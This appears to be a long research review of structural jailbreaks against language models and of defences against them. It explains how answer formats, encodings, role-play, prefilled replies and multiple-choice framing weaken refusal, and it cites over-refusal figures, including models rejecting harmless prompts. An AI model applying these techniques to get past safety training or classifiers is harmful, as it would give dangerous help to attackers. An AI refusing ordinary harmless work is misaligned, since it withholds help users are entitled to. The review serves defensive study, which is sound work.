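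Imposing an answer format requires only slightly more access than a chat window provides. The attacker needs a developer account with a service that accepts schemas or grammars, or a copy of an open model. Control over the format adds most to the threat against commercial models, whose weights the attacker doesn't have. In a finished product, the company that built it normally chooses the format and the user supplies only text. A carelessly written schema could then weaken the model's refusals even if no attacker has altered it.

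Pasting a schema into the prompt is an attack on prompt structure in StructTransform's sense, but enforcing the same schema as a grammar during decoding is not, because the prompt may then have no unusual structure. A model can respond to a pasted schema by breaking the format, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and safety training can encourage that. When the software enforces the schema, the model can refuse only in a form the grammar allows or through a separate channel the service provides. High success rates under constrained decoding are therefore poor evidence of how well a model resists structured prompts.

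Multiple-choice questions and typed imitations of role markers count as prompt structure because both are ordinary text. Removing the real markers or writing the start of the assistant's reply counts only if the service lets users control those parts of the conversation.

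## Why a change of form can weaken refusal

The usual explanation for structural attacks is mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model can follow a request in a form where it hasn't learned to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed this explanation in *Jailbroken*, along with a second, competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user might tell the model to start its reply with "Absolutely!" The instruction looks harmless, but a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text.

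### What each explanation predicts

If mismatched generalisation is the cause, the attack needs a form that the model can interpret but that was rare in its safety training, and training the model to refuse harmful requests in that form should stop the attack. If competing objectives are the cause, the attack should also work in plain English and should fail without the instruction that creates the conflict. More examples of refusal might then help less, because the conflict comes from what training rewards.

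Some earlier results fit each explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most harmful requests in JSON but few in SQL, which looks like a gap in its safety training. Competing objectives seem to explain why the success rate of a code-completion attack on GPT-4o fell by almost two-thirds when the sentences forbidding a refusal were removed.

Wei and colleagues tested their explanations by changing one part of an attack at a time. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' safety tests and labelled the replies by hand. The table shows how often two models from 2023 gave a harmful, relevant answer.

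| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Instruction to open with an agreeable phrase | 22% | 0% |
| Instruction to open with "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply both in base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Only the reply in base64 | 6% | 3% |
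| Agreeable phrase, rules and base64 together | 56% | 66% |

The attacks that rely on competing objectives behaved as predicted on GPT-4, where changing the opening phrase or reversing the rules removed most or all of the effect. The results are less clear for base64, the paper's main example of mismatched generalisation. Encoding the request alone worked on only three of the 32 requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude, and most of the effect required an encoded reply as well. To refuse, a model told to reply in base64 must either break the format or write its refusal in base64, which it has probably never been trained to do. The attack may therefore rely on competing objectives as well as mismatched generalisation.

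Asking for an answer in JSON is just as hard to classify, because Wei and colleagues list unusual output formats under mismatched generalisation and demands about style under competing objectives. One of their attacks, which demands the JSON style, succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 9% on Claude. Most structural attacks fit both categories, because they change the form of the request and also tell the model to complete a task in that form.

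### Attacks that combine several tricks

Mismatched generalisation also predicts that a model trained against several tricks separately may fail when they appear together, since safety training can't include every combination. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) tested this on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The attack combined a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert role, and a demand that the model rate its own answer in JSON. The success rate was 14.3% with the table alone and 71.4% with all three.

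These percentages are less precise than they look because they count categories of harm rather than individual prompts. The 70 prompts were split evenly among seven categories, ten in each, so 14.3% is one category and 71.4% is five. If the two attacks were equally strong, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

The table and the self-rating together reached five categories without the expert role, so the role added nothing to that pair. The role and the self-rating reached three, and the table and the role reached two. The self-rating might account for much of the success, but the comparison has no result for it alone.

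Shida and colleagues interpret the result as mismatched generalisation, but they also suggest that the extra tasks overload the model and leave it less capacity to reason about safety. Two experiments that they did not run could distinguish these explanations. One would check whether the model also fails when the extra work is harmless and familiar, as an overloaded model should. The other would train the model on combinations of tasks, which should help if the problem is a gap in its training.

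Yoosuf and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a model that resists tricks separately doesn't necessarily resist them in combination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted most of their JSON attacks, but it resisted few of those that added an encoding and a role-play scene. However, role-play introduces competing objectives, so this result doesn't isolate mismatched generalisation either.

### A model with a known gap in its training

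Outsiders cannot check which forms a commercial model's safety training covered. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* by training a small model on an artificial language. Each input paired an operation with the text to perform it on, much as a request can pair "design" with a bicycle or a bomb. The model then learned in safety training to output a blank token for unsafe pairings.

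To create a gap, the researchers left some operations out of safety training. Each of these did exactly the same thing as an operation that safety training had covered, but had a different name. They then compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, with the averages for safe inputs ($\mu_S$) and unsafe inputs ($\mu_U$):

$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x) - \mu_U \rVert - \lVert a(x) - \mu_S \rVert$$

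Here $a(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, and a positive $\tau$ means the activation is closer to the safe average. Safety training changed the weights in a way that mainly affected unsafe inputs, separating their activations from those of safe inputs. Successful attacks had activations much closer to those of safe inputs, and the weight change hardly affected these attacks.

This is good evidence that a gap in coverage can be enough to defeat refusal. However, Jain and colleagues also simulated competing objectives by combining a safe task with an unsafe one, and those attacks produced similar activations. Activations that resemble a safe request's can therefore show that an attack avoided triggering refusal, but not whether a gap in coverage or competing objectives caused it.

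### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Later work looks for more specific signals in real chat models. Researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, average the activations for each set at a chosen layer and token, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

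The result is a direction $v$ in the space of activations. The signal for a new prompt is how far its activation points along $v$.

The token position determines what the direction tracks. At the chat-template tokens after the user's message, the subtraction gives a refusal direction. Removing this direction from the activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. At the last token of the message itself, the same subtraction gives a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents the request as harmful.

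In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions nearly coincide in Llama's middle layers but separate in later layers, so a prompt can activate one without the other.

The researchers then measured three kinds of successful jailbreak. DAN is a widely shared role-play prompt that gives the model a persona without rules. PAIR has a second model rewrite the request repeatedly, and CodeAttack places the request in a code-completion task. The researchers also computed new directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies, to see whether the signals changed once the model began to answer. The table shows the results at layer 27 of Llama, and the pattern in Qwen was similar.

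| Prompt | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Strong |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Competing objectives would predict the role-play result, since the model detects the harm but its refusal signal is weak. The code result fits mismatched generalisation, since the model represents a harmful request in code almost the same way as a harmless one. The PAIR result is harder to interpret because PAIR's rewrites may make a request milder as well as disguise it, in which case a weaker harm signal would be partly correct.

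PAIR also shows the limits of these measurements, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active before the reply. With both DAN and PAIR, the signal was also strongly active during replies that went on to give harmful answers. Chua and colleagues argue that the signal during the reply comes too late to change it. That may explain why this later signal didn't prevent the harmful answers, but it can't explain why PAIR worked when the signal was active beforehand.

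The finding for code needs particular caution. According to the paper's analysis, CodeAttack replies separate from harmless ones, with moderate activity in both directions, but according to its discussion, the models treat CodeAttack as fully benign both before and during the reply. The plot behind the analysis also takes each attack's reading at the token where the signal peaks, which makes finding a signal more likely. The prompt directions came from ordinary chat requests, so a low reading for code may mean that the model represents harm differently in code rather than missing it.

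### The same question in a different format

Multiple-choice questions allow a closer comparison, because the subject stays the same while the format changes. Epifantsev and colleagues measured how closely prompts aligned with the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Hazardous questions that the model usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form but only about 0.035 as multiple choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

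The researchers also estimated which token the model ranked as most probable at each layer. With open-ended questions, the first word of a refusal became gradually more probable from about layer 11. With multiple-choice questions, an answer letter became the top-ranked token between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal never developed.

The demand for a single letter causes most of this effect, so the result looks more like competing objectives than a failure to understand an unfamiliar format. Multiple-choice questions are also familiar to language models. On Qwen3-8B the difference in refusal signal was much weaker, and the sample of refused questions was small.

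### How suffixes and prefilled answers differ

A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. An optimised suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the activations at the request's tokens. A structural attack can, because it replaces those tokens or puts new ones in front of them.

A suffix therefore has to act on the processing that follows the request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) tested one suffix on a small Qwen chat model with 128 harmful requests. The refusal signal stayed high when the researchers added random text but fell to about the level of harmless requests when they added the optimised suffix. This agrees with the attention hijacking found in later work, in which the suffix dominates the template tokens just before the reply. CodeAttack also leaves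 the refusal signal low, but apparently by weakening the harm signal first.

In a prefilled answer, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested four small models with a short agreeable opening. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. A classifier that read the model's activations at the end of the prompt still gave the answered requests an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1. Kwon points out that the opening could not have changed this score, since it comes after the prompt. The high score is still informative because it shows that the model answered requests that its activations clearly marked as harmful.

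Adding the harm direction back during the first half of the reply restored refusal in 42% of cases, about as much as adding it throughout. Adding it only in the second half restored refusal in 6% of cases, even at double strength. The early part of the reply seems to determine whether the model refuses, and a refusal becomes much less likely after that.

Kwon also blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the prefilled words. In a base model with no safety training, this cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The prefilled opening therefore works largely through ordinary text continuation, as Wei and colleagues had suggested, and doesn't need to disable a special safety mechanism. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, but the attack also cut refusals from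 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter model.

### Where role-play interrupts refusal

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) give a more detailed account of role-play. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic and grammar, and placed both in the same role-play prompts. Across four open models, refusal of the harmful requests fell from 41–99% to at most about 10%.

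The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between the harmful and harmless versions, first without role-play ($r$) and then with it ($\delta$). They scored how much of the original difference survived:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before in the original direction, and 0 means none of it remains there. In three of the models, when role-play turned a refusal into some other reply, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. When the model still refused, the score at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. This is close to what Chua and colleagues found for DAN, with different prompts and a better-matched set of harmless requests.

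The comparison had one flaw. On the Llama and Qwen models, the plain requests came with a system message that the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either case, so the missing message probably isn't the main cause.

The persona was the least important part of the prompt. Adding it to the other parts raised harmful compliance by 12.4 percentage points on average, compared with 53.7 points when the closing instructions about the task and output were added to the fictional scenario. Much of what people call role-play may therefore work the same way as a structural attack's instructions to fill in a form.

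Chowdhury and colleagues could restore refusal by editing the activations at the start of the assistant's turn, without changing the prompt, so the weakened signal does affect the outcome. But edits that reversed the effect of the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. The activations they found therefore influence refusal but aren't specific to harm.

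### Token patterns or harmful concepts

Yoosuf and colleagues conclude from their attacks that safety alignment "mostly relies on token-level patterns without recognizing harmful concepts". The results for query languages, sentence patterns and questions show that refusal does depend on form.

The forms that weaken refusal also differ between models. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) looked for internal features that suppress refusal and the kinds of prompt that activate them. For Qwen3.5-9B, these prompts were mostly natural-language framings, while for Ministral-3-8B they were structured inputs such as nested HTML and configuration lists. If safety training had taught both models the same general concept of harm, their weak points would probably be more alike.

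But the claim is too strong if it means that models respond only to suspicious words. Five small open models rarely refused malicious software requests written as engineering specifications, even when the requests kept the suspicious words. Kwon also tested the harm classifier on prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about killing a Python process. These scored 0.21 on average, while unsafe prompts from the same collection scored 0.49, so the classifier was evidently detecting more than alarming vocabulary. However, it gave 0.97 to harmful prompts phrased like its training examples, so phrasing still made a large difference.

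The harm signal that returns during a reply is further evidence against the strong claim. A model with no learned concept of harm shouldn't distinguish its own harmful answer from a harmless one after failing to make that distinction for the prompt. The signal may partly reflect harmful words in the answer, since the researchers derived it by comparing harmful and harmless text. But the role-play results also count against the claim, because there the model detects the harm in the request and still complies.

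The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that models do represent harm, but how well they detect it and whether they then refuse depend on the form of the text. A model that answers in prose is writing the kind of text in which it has learned to recognise harm. Replies to CodeAttack prompts are partly code, which may be why the harm signal returns less strongly in them.

### Whether more capable models are more exposed

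Yoosuf and colleagues expect structural attacks to become more dangerous as models improve, and Wei and colleagues made a similar argument about jailbreaks in 2023. A larger model learns to read more formats, but its safety training may not cover all of them.

Several comparisons seem to support this. The base64 attack succeeded on 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34% of those to GPT-4. In Chua and colleagues' tests, CodeAttack succeeded 35.0% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 68.8% on the 70-billion-parameter version. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that smaller and older commercial models answered its enciphered requests with gibberish rather than refusing them, so the attack's success rate on them was zero.

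In the last case the low rate plainly reflects poor comprehension. The same is true of GPT-3.5, which gave unclear replies to 29 of 32 harmful requests in base64. It also failed when Wei and colleagues gave it a harmless request in base64. Of its three clear replies to the harmful requests, one was harmful, about the same proportion as GPT-4's 11 out of 32. Three replies are far too few for a firm comparison, but they give no sign that GPT-3.5 was better at refusing what it understood.

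When two models can both read a prompt, the larger one is often safer. A popular role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 75% of requests to GPT-4. Yoosuf and colleagues' plain JSON and SQL attacks also worked slightly more often on Llama 3.2-3B than on the 90-billion-parameter version. But the smaller Llama model already answered more of the harmful requests when they were asked plainly, and the change of form had about the same effect on both models. Compared with the plain request, SQL raised the success rate by 69 percentage points on each, while JSON raised it by 66 points on the smaller model and 71 on the larger.

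Results from other kinds of attack give little support to a general rule. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that unfinished sentences, which invite the model to continue them, worked better than complete questions on every model tested. It also found that recent models resisted both more strongly. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most robust of the models tested, while one of the two attacks tested succeeded almost every time on some open models. The models in these comparisons differ in developer and safety training, so the results don't isolate the effect of capability either.

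Capability more clearly affects the quality of the answers. Weaker Claude models lost much of their accuracy with ciphers, but Zhu and colleagues found that GCG suffixes, which leave the request in plain language, reduced accuracy almost not at all at any level of capability. A weak model's difficulty with unusual formats therefore gives it some protection against structural attacks, but none against suffixes.

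A stronger model loses that protection, but better safety training can make up for it. GPT-5 is surely better at reading formal logic than GPT-4o-mini, yet it more often resisted harmful requests written that way.

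## Defences and what they cost

Some defences screen the prompt for signs of an attack without changing the model. The best-known ones look for properties of token-level suffixes that structured prompts mostly lack. Other defences change the model's training or check its answers, and these are more likely to work when the form of the attack changes.

### Filters that look for odd or fragile text

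A perplexity filter runs the prompt through a reference model and calculates how predictable its $n$ tokens are:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

A prompt whose tokens each had a probability of one in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt above a threshold, which separates GCG's gibberish from plain requests fairly well.

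An SQL query should also have low perplexity, because a model trained on a lot of code can predict most of the keywords and punctuation. Encoded text is less predictable, so a perplexity filter might catch attacks that add an encoding, but it would also block the encoded strings that programmers paste into chatbots for ordinary reasons.

SmoothLLM, an input-smoothing defence, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some random characters in each and runs the model on all of them. If the model refuses most of them, the user gets a refusal. A GCG suffix depends on its exact tokens, so changing a few characters often breaks it. If the model refuses 80% of altered copies, a majority vote over 11 copies results in a refusal about 99% of the time.

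These changes damage a query much less. With three letters changed, the rivers example becomes `SELECT nbme FROM rivers WHERE countrg = 'Framce' LIMIT 3;`, which a capable model can still read. If only 20% of the altered copies lead to a refusal, the same vote results in a refusal about 1% of the time, so smoothing would make the attack more reliable.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, argue that both defences rely on unnatural features of known attacks, which fluent text doesn't have. They also describe erase-and-check, which examines shortened versions of the prompt and so would help little against a query with no detachable suffix.

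### Refusal examples in more formats

Developers can also train the model to refuse harmful requests in the format where it fails to refuse them. Chen and colleagues tried this with multiple-choice questions that offer only harmful options. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on these questions, with refusals as the correct responses. The model then also began refusing harmless multiple-choice questions, apparently because it had learned to refuse the format.

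For the next attempt, they combined 210 harmful questions with 210 harmless ones in the same layout. On 60 new harmful questions, the attack success rate fell from 65% to zero. The model refused none of the 60 new harmless questions and answered 56 correctly, up from 52.

This fix takes few resources and works for one format on one small model. The attack succeeded in none of 60 attempts, but its true success rate could still be about 5%. The test questions also had the same layout as the training questions, so the experiment can't show whether the model would refuse the same requests written as SQL. If refusal spreads only between similar formats, developers will need harmful and harmless training examples for each family of formats, and more for combinations of them.

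A safety instruction in the system message needs no training at all. It cut GPT-4o's rate on the English questions from 34.3% to 1.3%.

### The same answer to plain and altered requests

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it already does to the plain version, for example by refusing. In the older form of the method, the model writes responses to the plain requests once, and developers fine-tune it to give the same responses to the disguised versions.

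Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed the procedure so that the model learns from its own current responses. They begin with two copies of the model. One copy, the student, reads the altered request $\tilde{x}$ and writes a response $y$. The other copy, the teacher, stays frozen and reads the plain request $x$. It writes nothing, but calculates how probable each token of the student's response would be after the plain request. For each token, the training signal is

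$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Suppose the student opens with "Sure" at a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives that word 0.001 because it would normally refuse. Then $\delta_t$ is 6.2, and training makes the student less likely to open this way. The student then writes new responses, and the process repeats.

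The researchers applied consistency training to three small and medium-sized open models, using 100 harmful requests paired with role-play rewrites. On 100 other requests with existing rewrites, the attack success rate fell from between 32% and 38% to at most 1%. They also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, rewarding it for successful attacks. This attack succeeded on 97% of the test requests against the undefended models and about 1% against the defended ones.

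The new version also preserved more of the model's general ability. The older one reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. The new version takes more compute to train, though, because the student must keep generating responses and the teacher must score all of them. Neither version requires extra compute once the model is in use.

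Some of the new refusals are debatable. In one test, the trained model declined to write a film scene in which a scammer deceives a victim, a request a screenwriter could reasonably make. Consistency training assumes that the added context changes nothing important, which is not always true.

Han and colleagues did not train on data formats, but their method seems well suited to them, since a helper model can turn any number of plain requests into queries. Harmless queries would be awkward to include, though. A teacher model given the request "List three rivers in France" would give a low score to a correct answer laid out as database rows, because such requests are usually answered with a sentence or a list. Leaving harmless queries out might cause the kind of over-refusal that Chen and colleagues saw, so developers would probably need a different training signal for them.

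### Training that changes the internal signals

Some defences act on a model's activations during training. Circuit Breakers fine-tunes the model to disrupt the activations associated with harmful output. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the activations and trains the model to behave safely anyway. In principle, neither depends on how an attacker words a request.

Yoosuf and colleagues tested both defences in early 2025 on versions of Llama 3 8B, using their benchmark of eight structured prompts per request. When the prompts were simple enough for these models to parse, at least one of the eight worked for at least 90% of the requests. However, LAT resisted prompts that combined a structure with an encoding surprisingly well.

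OpenAI's o1, which had learned to reason about safety policies before answering, did better. After four successive attack stages, the success rate was 77.9%, or 124 of 159 requests. The rate was 100% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2-90B, but those models faced all eight versions of the attack. Testing on o1 stopped at four because its long reasoning made each attempt expensive and the gains were shrinking. Further attempts might have succeeded on some of the other 35 requests.

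HARC, from Chua and colleagues, tries to repair the gap between detecting harm and refusing. For a harmful request, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the model's activations at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the same measure for the refusal direction at the template tokens that follow. The training penalty is

$$L = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

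so the model pays a penalty whenever either signal falls below a margin $m$. For a harmless request, the penalty applies when either signal is above zero. A matching pair of penalties covers the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the harm becomes apparent only there. Another term keeps the model's output on harmless prompts close to the original, and a last one trains it to write refusals. The formula raises each signal separately, so the coupling comes about indirectly as training pushes both up on the same requests.

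On Llama-3.1-8B, HARC cut the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2%. Only CodeAttack puts the request in a different format, so the table lists it separately. XSTest and CoCoNot are sets of prompts that test for over-refusal. RepBend, like HARC, reshapes activations. Preference training teaches the model to favour the better of two responses.

| Training on Llama-3.1-8B | Three prose attacks | CodeAttack | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused | General ability |
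|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 45.7% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 66.8 |
| Refusal examples | 5.8% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 27.5% | 64.7 |
| Preference training | 3.7% | 15.7% | 48.8% | 22.1% | 64.5 |
| Circuit Breakers | 6.8% | 27.7% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 66.6 |
| RepBend | 0.5% | 29.5% | 87.8% | 80.5% | 55.1 |
| HARC | 2.7% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 67.0 |
| HARC and preference training | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 19.5% | 66.0 |

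Every method worked well against prose attacks. Refusal examples made CodeAttack more successful, and the same happened on Qwen-2.5-7B, where its success rate rose from 41.7% to 50.5%. HARC cut the success rate of prose attacks by a factor of 17, but cut CodeAttack's by only about a sixth. Most of the 4.67 therefore comes from attacks that aren't structural.

Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens two signals that are already present, and CodeAttack prompts produce very little of either. They suggest including such prompts when computing the directions, but haven't tested this. HARC worked better against CodeAttack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where it cut the attack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%. Adding preference training helped a lot on the small Llama model. On Qwen, it reduced CodeAttack's success rate further but raised the average across all four attacks from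 13.3% to 26.0%.

A low attack success rate is not enough to make a defence useful. RepBend held the four attacks to an average success rate of 1.9% on Qwen by making the model refuse so broadly that it also rejected every prompt in both over-refusal sets.

### Checking the answer

A system that checks answers can work without having seen the format of the request in training. For example, a list of the Loire, the Seine and the Dordogne names the same rivers whether the user asked in English or in SQL. The advantage is only partial, because a structured request often produces a structured answer, and an unusual layout can mislead the system checking it.

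Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, use the model to check its own answer as it writes. At regular intervals, the software makes a temporary branch of the conversation and inserts the assistant marker from the chat template, as if a new reply were starting. In training, refusals come straight after this marker, and the researchers found that activations there separate harmful from harmless conversations far more cleanly than activations at ordinary words. In one version, the model continues the branch for up to 20 tokens, and the software stops the real answer if the branch contains a refusal. In the other, the software runs a linear classifier on the activations at the inserted marker.

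On Gemma-2-9B, the classifier version cut the average success rate of four attacks (GCG and three methods that write readable prompts) from over 50% to 2%. When the assistant's turn was prefilled with the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue in less than 25% of cases. With the branching version, it refused in more than 95% of cases, even after 500 tokens.

The classifier wrongly flagged only 0.4% of XSTest prompts and 0.3% of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Llama Guard 4, a separate model that screens conversations, flagged 13.2% of the MMLU questions.

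Each check by the internal classifier takes about 25 milliseconds, because the model has already processed the conversation. A separate guard model has to read the text again, which takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token answer. If the checks ran one after another, checking such an answer every 100 tokens would add roughly 2.5 seconds in total with the internal classifier and 25 seconds with the guard model.

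The main tests didn't include queries, schemas or unfinished programs. Chua and colleagues found a weaker harm signal in replies to CodeAttack than in replies to prose attacks, so a check that relies on the model's activations may work less well against CodeAttack. The classifier needs access to those activations, so only whoever runs the model can use it. A few harmful words can also reach the user before a check stops the answer.

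### Separate classifiers for prompts and answers

Anthropic's classifiers are the most thoroughly tested example of checks outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a first version in which one classifier checked prompts and another checked the answer while the model generated it. The developers trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. They also added altered versions of these examples, which should help the classifiers handle unusual formats.

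A classifier that reads only the answer can't judge a reply such as "B", which means nothing without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair of classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. To reduce computation, they screened exchanges with a classifier that needs little compute and sent only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. In the final version, the first stage is a linear classifier on the protected model's activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system then combines the two scores.

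Anthropic paid people to look for a single method that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
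|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in compute is large and convincing. The improvement in robustness is less certain because the final version faced the fewest attempts. At the first system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final version is probably more robust than the first system, but one discovery is too little evidence to conclude that it beats the two-stage system.

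Participants in the paid programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the programme found such an attack on the two-stage version either, but outside experts did, with considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% reported for the original system. Their own rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design. These classifiers cover only one narrow group of subjects, so a model that writes phishing messages in response to a JSON schema would be outside their scope.

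### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Most defence papers test against attacks that already exist. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that such tests are weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker who knows how it works. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

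Only two of the 12 defences mainly target jailbreaks, and the other ten target prompt injection. Attacks succeeded up to 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an automatically optimised safety instruction to the prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. The RPO result suggests that the simple instruction that worked so well on GPT-4o's multiple-choice answers may also be vulnerable.

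In Chua and colleagues' tests, the same method held four fixed attacks to 12.0% on average. The two studies used different requests and probably different versions of Llama, but a gap this large must come mainly from the difference in attackers. HARC's 9.2% comes from the same fixed attacks. Its developers say they haven't tested it against an attacker who knows how it works, so against such an attacker it could be much better than Circuit Breakers or no better.

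Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the defence's own confidence scores. Their results show that the defences can fail, but not how much work an ordinary attacker would need. They consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, but not sufficient alone. In a subset of the tests, people were more successful attackers than software. An automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case.

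By this standard, the evidence for consistency training is better than the evidence for HARC, because Han and colleagues trained an attacker against each defended model. But that attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed training budget. Anthropic's classifiers have had the most demanding tests, in which the testers had a financial reason to break them.

### Comparing the costs

The defences below faced different attacks, models and judges, so their success rates don't rank them.

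| Defence | Effect on attacks | Over-refusal | Cost | Tested on changed formats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Blocks gibberish suffixes | Blocks some unusual harmless text | One pass through a reference model | Little for it to detect |
| Smoothing | Breaks fragile suffixes | Altered harmless prompts may get worse answers | Several model runs per request | Little for it to detect |
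| Multiple-choice training | 65% to 0% | None in 60 harmless questions | 420 training examples | Yes, one format |
| Consistency training | 97% to about 1%, adaptive attacker | Some debatable refusals | Slower training | No, role-play only |
| HARC | 43.0% to 9.2% | 3.5% on XSTest, down from 10.9% | Fine-tuning, with access to weights | One code attack, 35.0% to 29.0% |
| Any-Depth Alignment (classifier) | Over 50% to 2% | 0.4% on XSTest | About 25 ms per check | Not in the main tests |
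| Constitutional Classifiers++ | One high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of real traffic | 3.5% of the earlier system's computing cost | Testers could choose any format |

Over-refusal remains a problem in models released in 2026. Anthropic reports that, in cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

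A false alarm does less harm if the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, describes classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to train rival models on Fable's output. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, and the user is notified. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch, though a session can contain many requests and some of the flags will have been correct.

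For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking. Its classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still block some harmless work and trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but less serious ones may exist.
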